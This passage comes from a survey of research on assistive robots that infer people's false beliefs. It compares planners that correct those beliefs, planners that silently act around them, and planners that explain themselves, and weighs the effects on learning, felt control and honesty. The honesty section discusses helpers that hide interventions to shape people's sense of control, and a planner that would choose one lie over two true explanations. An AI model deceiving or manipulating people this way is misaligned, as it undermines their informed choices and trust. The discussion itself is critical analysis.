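The planner then checks whether any remaining false belief matters. A *relevant belief divergence* is a difference between the person's beliefs and the facts that would change what they do or how the task turns out. If b_H is what the person believes and b_R is what the robot believes, Favier and colleagues count a divergence as relevant when

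actions open to the person under b_H ≠ actions open to the person under b_R

or when some action would have different effects under the two sets of beliefs. The planner assumes that the robot's own beliefs are always true.

If there is a relevant divergence, the planner searches for the smallest set of corrections that would remove it. It lists every fact the person is wrong about and tries correcting each one alone, then every pair, then every group of three, and so on, stopping at the first set that works. The person may still be wrong about other things, but not about anything that affects their next action. Every message carries the same penalty, so the smallest set also has the lowest total penalty. The search could become slow if the person were wrong about many relevant facts, because ten facts can form more than a thousand sets.

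Favier and colleagues call their test "myopic" because it doesn't check whether the change in the person's actions would do any harm. Suppose there are two packets of pasta and the person wrongly thinks one is empty. They believe they have fewer options than they really do, so the robot will correct them, even if they would have been just as happy with the other packet.

### Cooking pasta together

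In the main example, the robot adds salt to a pot and turns on the stove, and the person fetches the pasta and pours it in. The person can pour only when the salt is in and the stove is on. Anyone in the kitchen can see whether the stove is on, but not whether there is salt in the water.

If the robot goes first, it adds the salt while the person is still in the kitchen. The person then leaves to get the pasta from the next room, and the robot turns on the stove. When the person comes back, they see that the stove is on and already know about the salt, so the robot says nothing.

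If the person leaves first, they miss both actions. They will see the stove when they return, but they will still think the pot has no salt in it and won't pour the pasta. The robot therefore plans to tell them only about the salt.

In another version, somebody has moved the pasta to the kitchen, but the person thinks it is still in the other room. An older planner expected the person to go to that room and try, unsuccessfully, to pick it up. The new planner predicts that the person will notice the pasta in the kitchen and correct the false belief without a message from the robot.

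The planner is worse at predicting that people will notice when something is missing. If someone in the kitchen wrongly believes the pasta is there, the planner doesn't assume that looking around will change their mind, so it tells them where the pasta is. This may be unnecessary but does little harm.

Favier and colleagues compared the two planners on this task and on another in which a robot and a person fill boxes with balls and send them off. Each task had 512 starting states, and in 87.5% of them the person's beliefs differed from the robot's.

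| Task | Older planner: plans that worked | New planner: plans that worked | New planner: plans with at least one message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking pasta | 18.6% | 100% | 54.9% |
| Preparing boxes | 25.0% | 100% | 68.8% |

The older planner assumed that everyone immediately knew the effects of every action. It always succeeded when the person and the robot started with the same beliefs, but only about 11% of the time when they didn't. Most of its failures involved an action that somebody couldn't carry out. In the rest, the task stalled, for example because the person was waiting for the robot to add salt that was already in the pot.

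The new planner also sent messages selectively. At least a quarter of all its plans began with a divergence but needed no message. The 100% success rate is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because the plans were produced and tested under the same assumptions about what people notice. No people took part, and a real cook might come back with the pasta without looking at the stove.

### A person who knows they have missed something

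The pasta planner assumes that people who leave the room keep believing what they believed when they left. Someone who leaves while a robot is working would more likely expect it to have done something, without knowing exactly what. *An Epistemic Human-Aware Task Planner which Anticipates Human Beliefs and Decisions* (Shekhar, Favier and Alami, 2024) therefore keeps a list of all the situations the person would consider possible.

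In their example, a robot and a person sort cubes from two tables into two boxes. Cubes from the same table have to end up in the same box, but it doesn't matter which box. While the person goes to the other table for a white cube, the robot puts a red cube from the main table into box 1. On the way back, the person can imagine that the red cube is in box 1, in box 2, in the robot's hand or still on the table. The person can rule out the last two possibilities by glancing at the table and the robot.

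If the boxes are transparent, the person can also see which box holds the red cube, and the robot doesn't need to say anything. If they are opaque, the person doesn't know where to put the white cube. The robot can then wait for a question or tell the person that box 2 is empty.

When the main table also has a yellow cube, the robot can wait to place it until the person is watching. The person sees it go into box 1 and can work out that the red cube must be there too. The robot informs the person by doing something it had to do anyway.

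The earlier planner would have spoken as soon as the person returned, because it would have assumed they still thought box 1 was empty. The new planner can tell this false belief apart from uncertainty, which matters because an uncertain person may ask.

The extra detail makes planning much slower. With two cubes, opaque boxes and at most two robot actions while the person was away, the program took about 14 seconds. With three cubes and up to four actions, it took about three and a half hours. Shekhar and colleagues recommend the method for short, face-to-face interactions. Even in those, the robot would have to do much of this planning in advance.

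### Fixing the belief or fixing the world

The pasta and cube planners start with a task that the robot and the person have agreed on, but Pepper, the robot in *Proactive Robotic Assistance via Theory of Mind*, has to infer the person's goal. When Alice comes back to the kitchen and takes out a can of soup, Pepper infers that she is making soup, because taking out the can would be a wasted step if she wanted coffee.

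Pepper expects Alice's probable plan to fail because Bob has moved the bowl, so it works out another that would succeed. It then looks for the actions it could take, with the least effort, to make Alice's expectations about both plans match its own.

The researchers filmed three scenarios, each of which has two possible remedies:

| What the person gets wrong | Remedy that changes the world | Remedy that changes the belief |
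|---|---|---|
| Alice doesn't know that Bob has moved the bowl | Put the bowl back where she left it | Tell her where it is now |
| Alice is on the phone with her back turned when Bob takes the phone charger she was going to use | Bring the spare charger from the bedroom | Tell her that the charger is gone and that there is another in the bedroom |
| Bob is about to tell Alice about Eve's surprise party and thinks Eve has gone, but she is just outside the open door | Close the door | Send Bob a message that Eve is outside |

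The remedies in the middle column are a form of acting around the belief. Pepper changes the world so that the person's plan will work, rather than making the soup or charging the phone itself. The person may never discover that anything was wrong. For example, Bob can share his secret without learning that Eve nearly overheard it.

One group of viewers saw the full theory-of-mind version of Pepper, which replaced the charger and closed the door. They gave it higher ratings for helpfulness in all three scenarios than a second group gave a comparison version, and higher ratings for recognising, predicting and adapting to people's thoughts (p < 0.001 on every scale). The reported statistics imply about 40 viewers in each group. If one viewer were picked at random from each group, the one who saw the full version would have given the higher helpfulness rating about 80% of the time for the charger,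 86% for the bowl and 78% for the secret, counting ties as half.

These differences are large, but the viewers were judging staged videos. Pepper can't handle objects well, so the researchers put the charger in its hand and closed the door themselves between shots. The study shows that viewers like the behaviour, but not that Pepper could do it unaided or that a person in Alice's position would want it.

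The researchers also simulated what would happen without help. Someone who couldn't find an object had to search one place after another, and Pepper's information could shorten the search. In one condition, Pepper had false beliefs of its own and could send the person to the wrong place, which made the search longer. With the party secret, extra effort couldn't repair the mistake, because once Eve has heard about the party, Bob can't make her forget it. Pepper needed less than 2.5 seconds to find a remedy in the simpler tasks, but up to five minutes in some more complicated delivery tasks.

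A robot can help silently only if the person's own plan will lead them to what it changed. Pepper can return the bowl to the first cabinet without saying anything because Alice is going to look there. *Planning for Proactive Assistance in Environments with Partial Observability* (Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati, 2021) describes a case where silent help would be wasted. A commander at a disaster site has to find a medical kit but doesn't know which room it is in. A robot puts the kit in a wagon and leaves the wagon in a room near her. Unless she knows this, she will still search every room.

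The robot therefore shows her what is in the wagon on the way. Kulkarni and colleagues require that unrequested help make the person's task easier in a way she can recognise. Their planner also counts the time she spends waiting for the robot, because slow help can be worse than no help.

### Scoring a message by how much it changes the plan

Favier's test gives a yes-or-no answer. *GOMA*, whose name stands for Goal-Oriented Mental Alignment, uses a graded score instead. In this system, Ying, Jha and colleagues (2024), in *GOMA*, set out to align only the parts of the robot's and the person's minds that bear on the goal. The score for telling the person a fact is

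D_KL( what they would do if they knew it ‖ what they would do now ) − C

D_KL is the divergence measure used for Lunar Lander, and C is the penalty for speaking. Silence scores zero, so the robot speaks only if some message has a positive score.

Suppose the person is setting the table, and the plates are on the coffee table. To use invented numbers, the robot thinks there is a 90% chance that they will look in the fridge next and a 10% chance that they will go to the coffee table. If they knew where the plates were, these chances would be 5% and 95%. The divergence is

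0.95 × log(0.95 / 0.10) + 0.05 × log(0.05 / 0.90) ≈ 1.99

If C is 0.5, the message scores about 1.49 and the robot sends it. Telling them where the salmon is wouldn't change what they do, so that message scores −0.5 and the robot doesn't send it. The robot can score questions similarly, by how much the answer might change its own plan.

Ying and colleagues score a message by how much it would change the person's plan. They use this as a substitute for how much the message would help, because its effect on the whole task is hard to estimate. But hearing about a second fork might send someone in a new direction without saving them any time. Buehler and Weisswange's helper avoids this problem by predicting the outcome of each message.

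The first test of the system used a version of Overcooked, a cooking game, in which the robot and a simulated person worked in separate rooms and couldn't see each other. The team had to finish all the hot food at about the same time so that none got cold. Its score combined the number of steps, the number of messages and a penalty for cold food, and a lower score was better.

| Robot's rule for speaking | Average total cost |
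|---|---|
| Never speak | 65.05 |
| Report each finished step and regularly ask about progress | 72.0 |
| GOMA | 58.06 |

The robot that gave regular updates did worse than the silent one on this measure, so speaking helped only when the robot chose its messages well.

In a simulated home, the task went 55.8% faster with GOMA's help than when the person worked alone. A robot that shared random facts the person didn't know sent an average of 5.41 messages per task, most of them irrelevant. An assistant built on a language model sent 3.03, but it reported only on its own part of the task. Language models have improved a lot since then, so this comparison is weak evidence of what current ones would do.

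Twelve people then worked with each type of robot and finished fastest with GOMA. The robot that shared random facts was no better than a silent one, because people stopped paying attention to it. A fixed penalty per message doesn't account for this effect, since an irrelevant message can also make people ignore the next useful one. Participants also thought that GOMA understood their goal and that the language-model assistant didn't, although both used the same method to infer the goal. They apparently judged the robots' understanding by whether the messages were useful.

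The results are more about ignorance than false beliefs. The robot initially assumed that the person didn't know where anything was, and in a typical task each partner had seen objects that the other was looking for. The same score applies to a person who is confidently wrong, but these experiments don't show how well it works in that case.

### A house that someone has rearranged

False beliefs are much more common in the main test of *Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments*. A person leaves a simulated home tidy, and while they are out, their children throw a party and move most of the objects. The person comes back, walks through the rooms with a robot following, and then wants to start an activity such as cooking or doing the laundry.

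The robot doesn't see the person all the time, so it guesses their route between sightings and works out what they must have passed. Its estimate of where the person thought each object was was off by about 36 centimetres on average, and part of this error came from the simulator. After the walk, the person still had false beliefs about some objects, so the robot had something useful to tell them.

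Many of these mistakes didn't matter, because someone who wants to cook doesn't need to know where the toothbrush is. The robot used a language model to identify which misplaced objects were relevant to the activity, and the researchers checked the results against a list they had written by hand.

| Method | Share of its notifications that were relevant | Share of the relevant objects it mentioned |
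|---|---|---|
| Language model, all objects together, with reasoning | 56% | 86% |
| Language model, one object at a time, with reasoning | 77% | 41% |
| Language model, one object at a time, yes or no only | 76% | 33% |
| Smaller text classifier | 46% | 72% |
| Random choice | 8% | 50% |

The researchers prefer the second method because they expect people to mind an irrelevant notification more than a missing one. Some GOMA participants did stop listening to the talkative robot, which supports this view. But the second method fails to mention more than half of the objects the person needs to know about. That may be acceptable when the object is a misplaced sponge, but the researchers also suggest using the system to warn factory workers about hazards they haven't noticed. There, the first method's higher coverage would probably be worth the extra interruptions.

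"Relevant" also has a looser meaning here than in the pasta planner. The system checks that the person is wrong about an object and that the object is useful for the activity, but not that the mistake would change what the person does. For example, a cook might be wrong about where one knife is but already be holding another. The simulated person also noticed everything in view, so the accuracy of the robot's estimate shows how well it tracked what was visible, not what a real person would notice.

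### When the person is wrong about the robot

All of these robots treat their own information as correct and the person as wrong about the world. But people can also be wrong about the robot, including what it has seen and can do.

*Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (Besch, Mai et al., 2026) addresses such mistakes in the use of a wheelchair-mounted robot arm for people with severe motor impairments. The user steers the arm, and the robot offers to complete actions it recognises, such as grasping a cup. When the robot doesn't offer the action the user expects, the user can ask why. A language model then matches the question to the robot's records and looks for the difference between the user's assumptions and those records.

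For example, the user may ask why the robot can't pick up a toy pineapple, and learn that it has no information about pineapples. The robot may have information about purple mugs in general but not have detected the one on the table. It may never have learned to cut an apple. Or it may reject a request to pour from a thermos because it hasn't registered that its arm is already holding the thermos.

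In that last case the false belief is the robot's, so its explanation also gives the user a chance to correct it. If the robot says it can't open the microwave because the door is already open, the user can reply that the door is closed. The robot then updates its record and offers to open it. But it doesn't check every such correction against the camera, so a mistaken user could pass the mistake on to the robot.

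Besch and colleagues tested the system on 40 recorded situations, three times each. Its explanations were always correct about whether the robot had located an object, and correct 78.8% of the time about which condition for an action was missing. Many of the errors came from odd names in the robot's records. A kitchen cabinet was listed under its product name, "ikea_bagganas", which the language model sometimes interpreted as an IKEA bag. Adding a small dictionary raised the 78.8% to 92.4%. The researchers haven't yet tested whether users find the explanations helpful. The robot explains itself only when asked, so it doesn't have to decide whether a mistake is worth mentioning.

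### Model reconciliation

The term *model reconciliation* comes from research on robots that explain their plans. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, start from the idea that a plan needs no explanation if it is the best one the person could have thought of. If the plan looks strange, the robot can change the person's picture of the task until the plan looks best to them too. In symbols, if π is the robot's plan, M_H is the person's model of the robot's task and E is the explanation, the robot wants

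cost of π under (M_H + E) = cost of the best plan under (M_H + E)

Their example is Fetch, a one-armed robot that may fall over if it drives without first tucking in its arm and lowering its body. Someone who doesn't know this expects it to pick up a block, drive across the room and put the block down. Fetch tucks in its arm before driving, which looks like a wasted step.

The person doesn't know three things about Fetch: it must tuck in its arm before driving, it must also lower its body, and tucking in the arm lowers the body automatically. The robot only needs to explain the first, because its plan is then the shortest one the person can think of. The program finds such explanations by searching for the smallest set of corrections, much as the pasta planner does.

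But a short explanation can fail once the person learns more. Suppose the person then learns that Fetch must also lower its body before driving, but not that tucking in the arm does this. They will expect a separate step for lowering the body, and Fetch's plan will look wrong again. Chakraborti and colleagues also define a longer kind of explanation that no further correction can undermine. The robot therefore has to choose between keeping its explanation as short as possible and saying enough to prevent later confusion.

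### Conforming or explaining

When a robot's best plan would look strange to a person, the robot can also follow the plan the person mistakenly expects. That plan often works but is slower or less efficient. Sometimes it isn't feasible, as with Fetch, which might fall over if it drove off with its arm stretched out.

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2017), in *Balancing Explicability and Explanations*, combine the two options. Their robot chooses a plan π and an explanation E that minimise

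|E| + α × (cost of π − cost of the robot's best plan)

where |E| is the number of facts it has to explain. The robot must be able to carry out the plan, and the plan must look best to the person after the explanation. The constant α sets how much the robot minds inefficiency compared with talking.

Suppose a supervisor is watching a robot cross a damaged building. She expects it to take a route that lasts 16 minutes, because she thinks that rubble would slow it down on the others. In fact, somebody has cleared the rubble. A 12-minute route uses one corridor that she is wrong about, and a 10-minute route uses two others. With these invented numbers, the costs are:

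| Route | Facts to explain | Cost if α = 0.1 | Cost if α = 0.3 | Cost if α = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 minutes | 0 | **0.6** | 1.8 | 3.6 |
| 12 minutes | 1 | 1.2 | **1.6** | 2.2 |
| 10 minutes | 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 | **2.0** |

When α is 0.1, explaining one fact counts as much as ten minutes of delay, so the robot says nothing and takes the slow route. When α is 0.6, it takes the fastest route and explains both facts. At values in between, it corrects one false belief and acts in line with the others. A robot that chose its fastest route before looking for the shortest explanation would never find this compromise.

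A low α makes sense for a robot with a poor radio link, such as one in a collapsed building or on Mars. Chakraborti and colleagues also suggest that, after a software update, a robot could introduce a few new movements with an explanation and otherwise keep to its old behaviour to avoid alarming the user.

Counting facts is a crude way to measure the cost of an explanation, because some facts are much harder to understand than others. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024), in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, use a more general formula:

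α × cost of the plan + β × cost of the explanation + γ × cost of leaving the person puzzled

The cost of the explanation can now include the person's effort in understanding it. The last term also lets the robot take the fast route without explaining why. In the example, with α = 0.3 and β = 1, the 12-minute route has a total cost of 0.3 × 12 + 1 = 4.6. The 10-minute route without an explanation has a cost of 3 plus the penalty for puzzling the supervisor, so the robot will choose it if that penalty is less than 1.6.

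To use any of these formulas, the robot needs to know what the person believes about it. The basic methods also assume the person can plan as well as the robot. A supervisor who knows that both corridors are clear but can't work out how they connect will still find the robot's route strange, and more facts about the rubble won't help her.

Sometimes the robot's actions make an explanation unnecessary. Sreedharan and colleagues give the example of a robot that shows an onlooker a door is unlocked by opening it. Similarly, if the supervisor is watching live video of the robot, she will see from its drive through the corridors that they are clear. If she has to approve the route beforehand, the robot will need to tell her they are clear.

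## What the person loses when a mistake is silently absorbed

A Lunar Lander player who lands safely because a helper altered their commands gets what they wanted. But they may still misjudge gravity, overestimate their control over the spacecraft, and not know that anything intervened. Experiments have measured how help affects learning and the feeling of control. Whether silent help is also dishonest is more a matter of argument than of measurement.

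### Learning

People improve an internal model by noticing when something doesn't happen as they expected. Reddy's helper gives the player the result closest to what they expect, so the better it works, the fewer surprises the player has to learn from.

If a player corrects a share r of the discrepancy they see at each landing, and the helper hides a share h of it, then

new error = old error × (1 − r × (1 − h))

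Suppose, to use invented numbers, the player thinks gravity is 40% weaker than it is, and r is 0.2. After ten landings without help, the error falls to about 4%. With a helper that hides 80% of the discrepancy, it falls only to about 27%, and with a perfect helper it stays at 40%. Some people might learn even less because they ignore small surprises, as one kind of simulated learner did in Tian and colleagues' experiments.

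*Cyber Racing Coach* (Shen, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when the help stops. Forty-eight people steered a simulated race car while software controlled its speed. They did eight runs without help, 25 training runs and, after a ten-minute break, eight more runs without help. During training, one group had no help. Another had full help, in which a motor in the steering wheel cancelled the driver's force and steered for them. A third started with full help and gradually lost it.

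The scores, out of 100, combine lap time, staying on the track and how much of the lap the driver completed.

| Help during training | Score before training | Score at the end of training | Score afterwards, without help |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.5 | About 70 | 68.0 |
| Full | 39.2 | About 95 | 63.4 |
| Fading | 49.6 | About 85 | 86.8 |

For the third group, the amount of help depended on the driver's last score, with 90 as the pass mark. A score of 95 would reduce the help by 7.5 points out of 100, while a score of 70 would increase it by 16. The program then adjusted the amount of help towards a schedule that ended with none.

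The drivers with full help lost about 30 points when it stopped, so their assisted scores were a very poor guide to their skill. But they had improved by about 24 points since the start, the same as the people who practised alone, so full help doesn't seem to have reduced learning. Full help also isn't a close match for Reddy's helper, because it ignored wrong steering instead of giving it the effect the driver intended. The fading group did best, but they also received advice on how to work with each level of help, which may explain some of their advantage.

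Another approach is to help with everything except the skill the person needs to practise. Srivastava, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Autonomy for Proximal Teaching*, compared people's driving with and without help to see whether steering, braking or throttle use improved most with assistance. Each driver then practised for five minutes with full control of that skill while the program mostly controlled the other two. Lap times without help improved by 29 seconds on average, compared with 11 seconds for people who practised alone. The number of times drivers crossed lane lines fell by 33.5, compared with 3.4. One participant said of the earlier, general help that "it was hard for me to know how to improve my driving skills". The researchers didn't test a group that practised with general help throughout, so the experiment doesn't show how much difference the targeting made.

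Bragg and Brunskill, in *Fake It Till You Make It* (2020), call assistance that also promotes learning *learning-compatible performance support*. Their method, Stochastic Q Bumpers, lets some mistakes through. Srivastava, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Proximal State Nudging*, describe how it compares the learner's action with the best one:

gap = value of the best action − value of the learner's action

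If the gap is below a threshold, the helper lets the learner's action through. Above the threshold, the helper overrides it with a probability proportional to the gap. In Lunar Lander, the helper might let the player fire the engine slightly late and learn from it, but would probably block a mistake that was about to cause a crash. Bragg and Brunskill report that the method greatly improved learning while still providing a lot of support, including in a complex flight control task.

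This method needs good estimates of the value of every action, which are hard to get for real driving. Srivastava and colleagues instead estimate how much a person could learn from each situation:

learnability = expected score with help − expected score without help

Learnability is low if the person can already manage alone or if help doesn't improve the result. The helper guides the person towards situations with high learnability, then reduces its help there so that the person can connect the results with their own actions. On a scale from 0 to 1, a learnability of 0.75 would reduce the helper's share of control from 0.8 to 0.2.

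The researchers tested the method in a driving simulator with 60 people, half of them racing and half practising parallel parking. In each task, ten people practised with the method, ten with ordinary blended control and ten alone. Racers who practised with the method improved their unassisted lap times about five times as much as those who used blended control, and had fewer than half as many collisions during practice as those who practised alone. But the racers who practised alone improved their lap times most. In the parking task, the learning advantage appeared mainly when people started from an unfamiliar angle, and blended control was safer during practice. The method is therefore a compromise between safety and learning, although the researchers say it resolves the conflict between them.

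People may misjudge how much they have learned. In Tian and colleagues' study with the drifting robot arm, participants steered better when the robot was teaching them, but they didn't report a significantly greater improvement in their performance (p = 0.689) or understanding of the robot (p = 0.299). Players using Reddy's helper, by contrast, felt that they understood the game's physics better, even though the helper had partly hidden the physics from them. To find out whether a helper is teaching people, a designer will have to take the help away and test them.

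Because the driving experiments measured skill rather than beliefs, they can't separate the effect of keeping a false belief from the effect of getting less practice at the movements.

When a person is mistaken about where something is, what they lose can depend on how the assistant helps. If Leonardo releases cookies from a dispenser, the person may still think there are cookies in box A and look there next time. If Pepper puts Alice's bowl back where she left it, her belief about the bowl becomes true again, so she has nothing to correct.

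### The feeling of control

Psychologists call the feeling of causing events through one's own actions the *sense of agency*. According to the *comparator model*, people feel this when the result of an action matches what they expected.

For someone with a false internal model, this can favour a helper that changes their commands. On the scrambled grid, for example, a user who presses "left" gets the result they expect only if the helper substitutes a different key. Reddy's Lunar Lander players felt that the game carried out more of their *intended* actions when the helper altered their commands.

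Other kinds of help reduce the feeling of control. Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025), in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, had 24 people use a joystick to guide a robot arm to a small can. The direction of the arm's movement came from

executed command = α × robot's command + (1 − α) × person's command

with α set to 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. After each setting, participants rated statements such as "I felt as if I was causing the movement I saw." Their ratings fell on all four statements as the robot's share increased. Trials in which people felt more in control also tended to have longer, less efficient paths (r = 0.52).

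The researchers suggest estimating part of this loss from the angle between the person's command and the one the robot executes. If someone pushes the joystick left while the robot is heading forward, the arm moves at 45 degrees to their command when α is 0.5 and about 72 degrees when α is 0.75. Larger angles tended to go with lower ratings.

Even so, few participants chose to do without help. When they could set α with a dial, its average was close to 0.5 in 53.6% of 192 trials, near 1 in 20.3%, and 0 in only 4.7%. Many participants may have accepted the default, since the dial started at 0.5 and in two thirds of the trials they didn't move it after the trial began.

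In this experiment, the robot pulled the arm towards a goal it already had, without inferring what the person expected each joystick movement to do. The participants had also practised with the arm, so they may have had few false beliefs for the robot to compensate for.

Wen, Yamashita and Asama (2015), in *The Sense of Agency during Continuous Action*, tested help that only blocked errors. Seventeen students used two keys to steer a moving dot into a square. The dot responded after 100, 400 or 700 milliseconds, which made it easy to press the wrong key or hold a key too long. In half the trials, whenever the dot was already heading roughly towards the square, the computer ignored key presses that would turn it away.

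The computer discarded 31.5% of key presses at the shortest delay and 50.4% at the longest. Yet people felt more in control with this help than without it at the two longer delays, and equally in control at the shortest. Only one person noticed that many of their commands had no effect when the dot was heading for the square.

Wen and colleagues explain this with what they call goal-directed inference. When people can't easily match each action to its effect, they judge their control by how well the task is going. A statistical model of the ratings supported this explanation because the help was related to felt control only through better performance. The model's perfect fit, which the researchers also cite, is weak evidence. The simplified model included every path from the delay and the help to performance and felt control, so it would have fitted almost any result.

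Better evidence comes from an experiment in which success depended mostly on luck. Oishi, Tanaka and Watanabe (2018), in *Feedback of action outcome retrospectively influences sense of agency*, asked people to steer a dot, which responded with a delay, past obstacles to a target that kept changing colour unpredictably. They succeeded if the target was white when the dot arrived and failed if it was blue. The steering was almost identical in both cases, but people felt they had been more in control when they succeeded. Ratings of control can therefore rise when actual control does not, and some of the ratings in Lunar Lander may have risen this way.

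What people say about their control can also differ from less direct measures. *The experience of agency in human-computer interactions* describes an experiment by Coyle and colleagues in which a computer helped people move a mouse pointer to a target. Clicking the target produced a sound after a short interval, and participants estimated the interval's length. People usually judge such intervals as shorter when they feel they caused the effect. This shortening remained with mild help but was significantly weaker with medium and high help. Unlike most participants in Wen's study, these participants knew that the amount of help varied.

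Experience seems to matter too. In *AssistDLO* (2026), people remotely controlled robots to handle flexible objects such as cables. Novices preferred help that physically altered the robot's movements, whereas experts preferred visual aids that left their commands unchanged. Experts also reported a significantly greater loss of authority with one form of physical help than with no help. They already had clear expectations of how the robot would respond and found the interventions harder to anticipate.

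People can feel more in control when the result matches their intention, even if the machine doesn't do what they told it to. This seems most likely when the task is hard and the help prevents errors or produces the result they expected. If they already know how the machine will respond, the same kind of interference can feel like someone else taking over.

However, feeling in control doesn't give a person actual control. A player who doesn't know that the computer is discarding half of their key presses can't object when it discards one it should have kept.

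### Honesty

Under the definition applied earlier to the tilt indicator, a helper that leaves a false belief in place deceives the person only if it also intentionally causes their decision.

Suppose the friend fetches real gin from the kitchen and says nothing about the petrol. The man still has a false belief about the bottle on the table, but the friend didn't create it and isn't using it to influence what he does. This silence isn't deception, although it may be careless if the man could reach for the bottle later. It would be deceptive if the friend stayed quiet to keep the man from throwing the petrol away, because the friend would then be using the false belief to control his decision.

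The friend could also pour the gin behind the man's back, so that he thinks it came from the bottle on the table. The friend says nothing false, and the man gets what he wanted, but the friend has arranged the evidence to preserve his false belief. Telling him "Yes, this is from the bottle on the table" would be a lie.

Reddy's helper is harder to classify. It makes the lander behave as the player expects. This can preserve the player's false belief about the physics and create a second false belief, that the game is executing their commands unchanged. If the designers only want safe landings, these beliefs are side effects. But Wen and colleagues suggest that automation could strengthen people's sense of agency by improving their performance without their awareness. A designer who followed this suggestion would hide the help to affect what people believe about their own control.

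The researchers warned participants that the dot would sometimes respond late or be out of their control, but didn't mention that the computer would be helping. A fuller warning, such as "the computer may ignore a key press that would turn you away from the target", would have removed most of the deception without interrupting anyone during the task.

Telling people that they were helped might not remove their feeling of control. According to *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?*, people's judgements of their own agency follow their performance even when they know it is largely due to external factors. Collier's participants, who knew about the robot's help, felt less in control as the help increased, but the robot also changed the direction of their movements. An experiment that gave everyone the same help and told only half of them about it would show whether disclosure itself reduces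 the feeling of control.

Sreedharan and colleagues point out that the models of people's beliefs that let a robot explain its plans can also let it deceive people. In the earlier example of the damaged building, the robot had to tell its supervisor two true facts to make the 10-minute route look best to her. It could instead falsely tell her that the 16-minute route was blocked. If she thought the 10-minute route was the next best, this one lie would replace the two explanations. A program that only minimized the number of messages would choose the lie, so its designers have to require the explanations to be true.

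Sreedharan and colleagues accept that white lies help people get along but doubt that we want AI systems to tell them. They also worry that people who mistake a system that models their minds for a simple tool can't be on their guard against manipulation. An assistant that infers a person's false beliefs is such a system, even if it never says anything untrue.

A helper can refuse a request without being dishonest or working against the person. Martin and Olson (2013) found that three-year-olds would withhold an object someone had asked for if it wouldn't work and offer one that would, overriding the request to serve the person's goal. Someone who is offered a different object can see the substitution and turn it down, but a player can't do that when a program silently replaces their commands.

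Machines can have trouble telling a person's request from their goal. In one of Tian and colleagues' simulations, a person wants to move a robot arm straight to a cup. The robot knows that this kind of grasp often fails and that approaching from above works better, so it tries to change the person's preference. This overrides only a request if the person chose the straight path because it seemed easiest, but it overrides part of their goal if they wanted to keep the arm away from something fragile above the cup. The simulation assumes that the robot knows best, and the researchers acknowledge that robots will often fail to represent the difference between a person's underlying goal and the smaller aims that serve it.

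## When acting around a mistake is better than correcting it

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill describes a man about to walk onto an unsafe bridge and a bystander who has no time to warn him. Mill says the bystander may seize the man and turn him back without really infringing his liberty, because liberty consists in doing what one desires, and the man "does not desire to fall into the river".

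The bystander knows that the bridge is unsafe, knows what the man wants to avoid, and can't warn him in time. If there were time to shout, this argument would no longer justify grabbing him. Turning him back also does only part of what acting around a belief usually does, because it keeps him out of the river but doesn't get him across.

Mill gives a different answer when there is only a danger that the bridge will fail. Only the man can then judge whether his reason for crossing is worth the risk. A doctor hurrying to a patient might accept a risk that someone out for a walk would not. The bystander should therefore warn him and let him choose, unless he is a child, delirious, or too excited or absorbed to think clearly.

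If a bridge is certain to collapse, there is almost no reason to cross it, so a man who steps onto it must be mistaken. If it only might collapse, he may be mistaken, or he may know the risk and accept it. Holding him back by force would stop him in either case, whereas a warning lets him turn back if he didn't know about the danger and carry on if he accepts it.

Mill also thought the law could require sellers to label poisons, since the buyer "cannot wish not to know" that a drug is poisonous. He objected to requiring a medical certificate for every sale because it would make poisons expensive and sometimes impossible to get for legitimate uses. A label corrects the false belief at almost no cost and leaves the buyer free to use the drug.

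### The cases side by side

The helpers in earlier sections worked under very different conditions. Some entries in this table are judgements, because the experiments rarely varied these features.

| Case | What the belief is about | Time to correct it | Easy to put into words? | Does the mistake recur? | Helper there next time? | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mill's bridge | State | None | Yes | Rarely | Probably not | Stop the man |
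| Toddler and caterpillar | State | Plenty | Yes, or by pointing | Rarely | Unlikely | Fetch the toy; some children also told him |
| Leonardo and the snacks | State | 30–45 seconds | Yes, but the rules forbade talking | Rarely | Unknown | Release a matching snack, or point |
| Pepper and Alice's bowl | State | Plenty | Yes | Sometimes | Usually | Put the bowl back, or tell her |
| Salt in the pasta water | State | Enough | Yes | Sometimes | Yes, during the task | Tell the cook |
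| Tilt indicator | State | Almost none | Partly | Constantly | Only with the altered display | Change the display |
| Lunar Lander physics | Internal model | Almost none | Poorly | Constantly | Only when switched on | Change the commands |
| Drifting robot arm | Internal model | Minutes of practice | Poorly | Constantly | Only during practice | Exaggerate the drift to teach it |
| File permissions in SPIRIT | Internal model | Plenty | Yes | Sometimes | When the user asks | Explain, and sometimes offer another way |

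The type of false belief doesn't determine whether an assistant should correct it or act around it. SPIRIT explained a mistake about what a command would do, while Pepper could deal with a mistake about a bowl by moving the bowl. It seems to matter more whether the person has time for an explanation and whether words would help. A cook can take in a short sentence about the salt, but a Lunar Lander player can't stop for a lesson during the descent, and a sentence about gravity probably wouldn't improve their timing.

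Whether the helper would be available next time had little influence on most of these designs, although it matters a great deal to the person. Reddy and colleagues measured how well people played with their helper, and the players enjoyed the assisted games more (5.92 against 3.92 on a seven-point scale). That may be enough for someone who plays for fun and can leave the helper on, but not for a pilot who will later have to fly without it.

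The pasta planner's test doesn't account for the future either. Favier and colleagues suggest that a smarter planner would consider the person's future actions before deciding whether to correct the person and how much to say.

### A rule for choosing

The rule below is an illustration made up for this comparison, not a result from any of the studies. It uses these quantities:

- c is the cost of correcting the person, including the interruption.
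- q is the chance that the correction sticks.
- r is the chance that the helper has read the person rightly.
- n is the number of occasions, including this one, when the helper would absorb the mistake, at a cost of a each time.
- m is the number of occasions when the helper is absent and the person loses L.
- H is the harm of serving a goal that the helper has misread.

A helper that acts around the belief pays a on each of the n occasions, and the person loses L on each of the m others. If the helper has misread the person, the harm is H instead. The expected cost is

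r(na + mL) + (1 − r)H

A helper that corrects the belief pays c straight away. If it has read the person rightly but the correction doesn't stick, the same later costs follow as before. If it has misread the person, they can tell it so, and the rule assumes that nothing more is lost. The expected cost is

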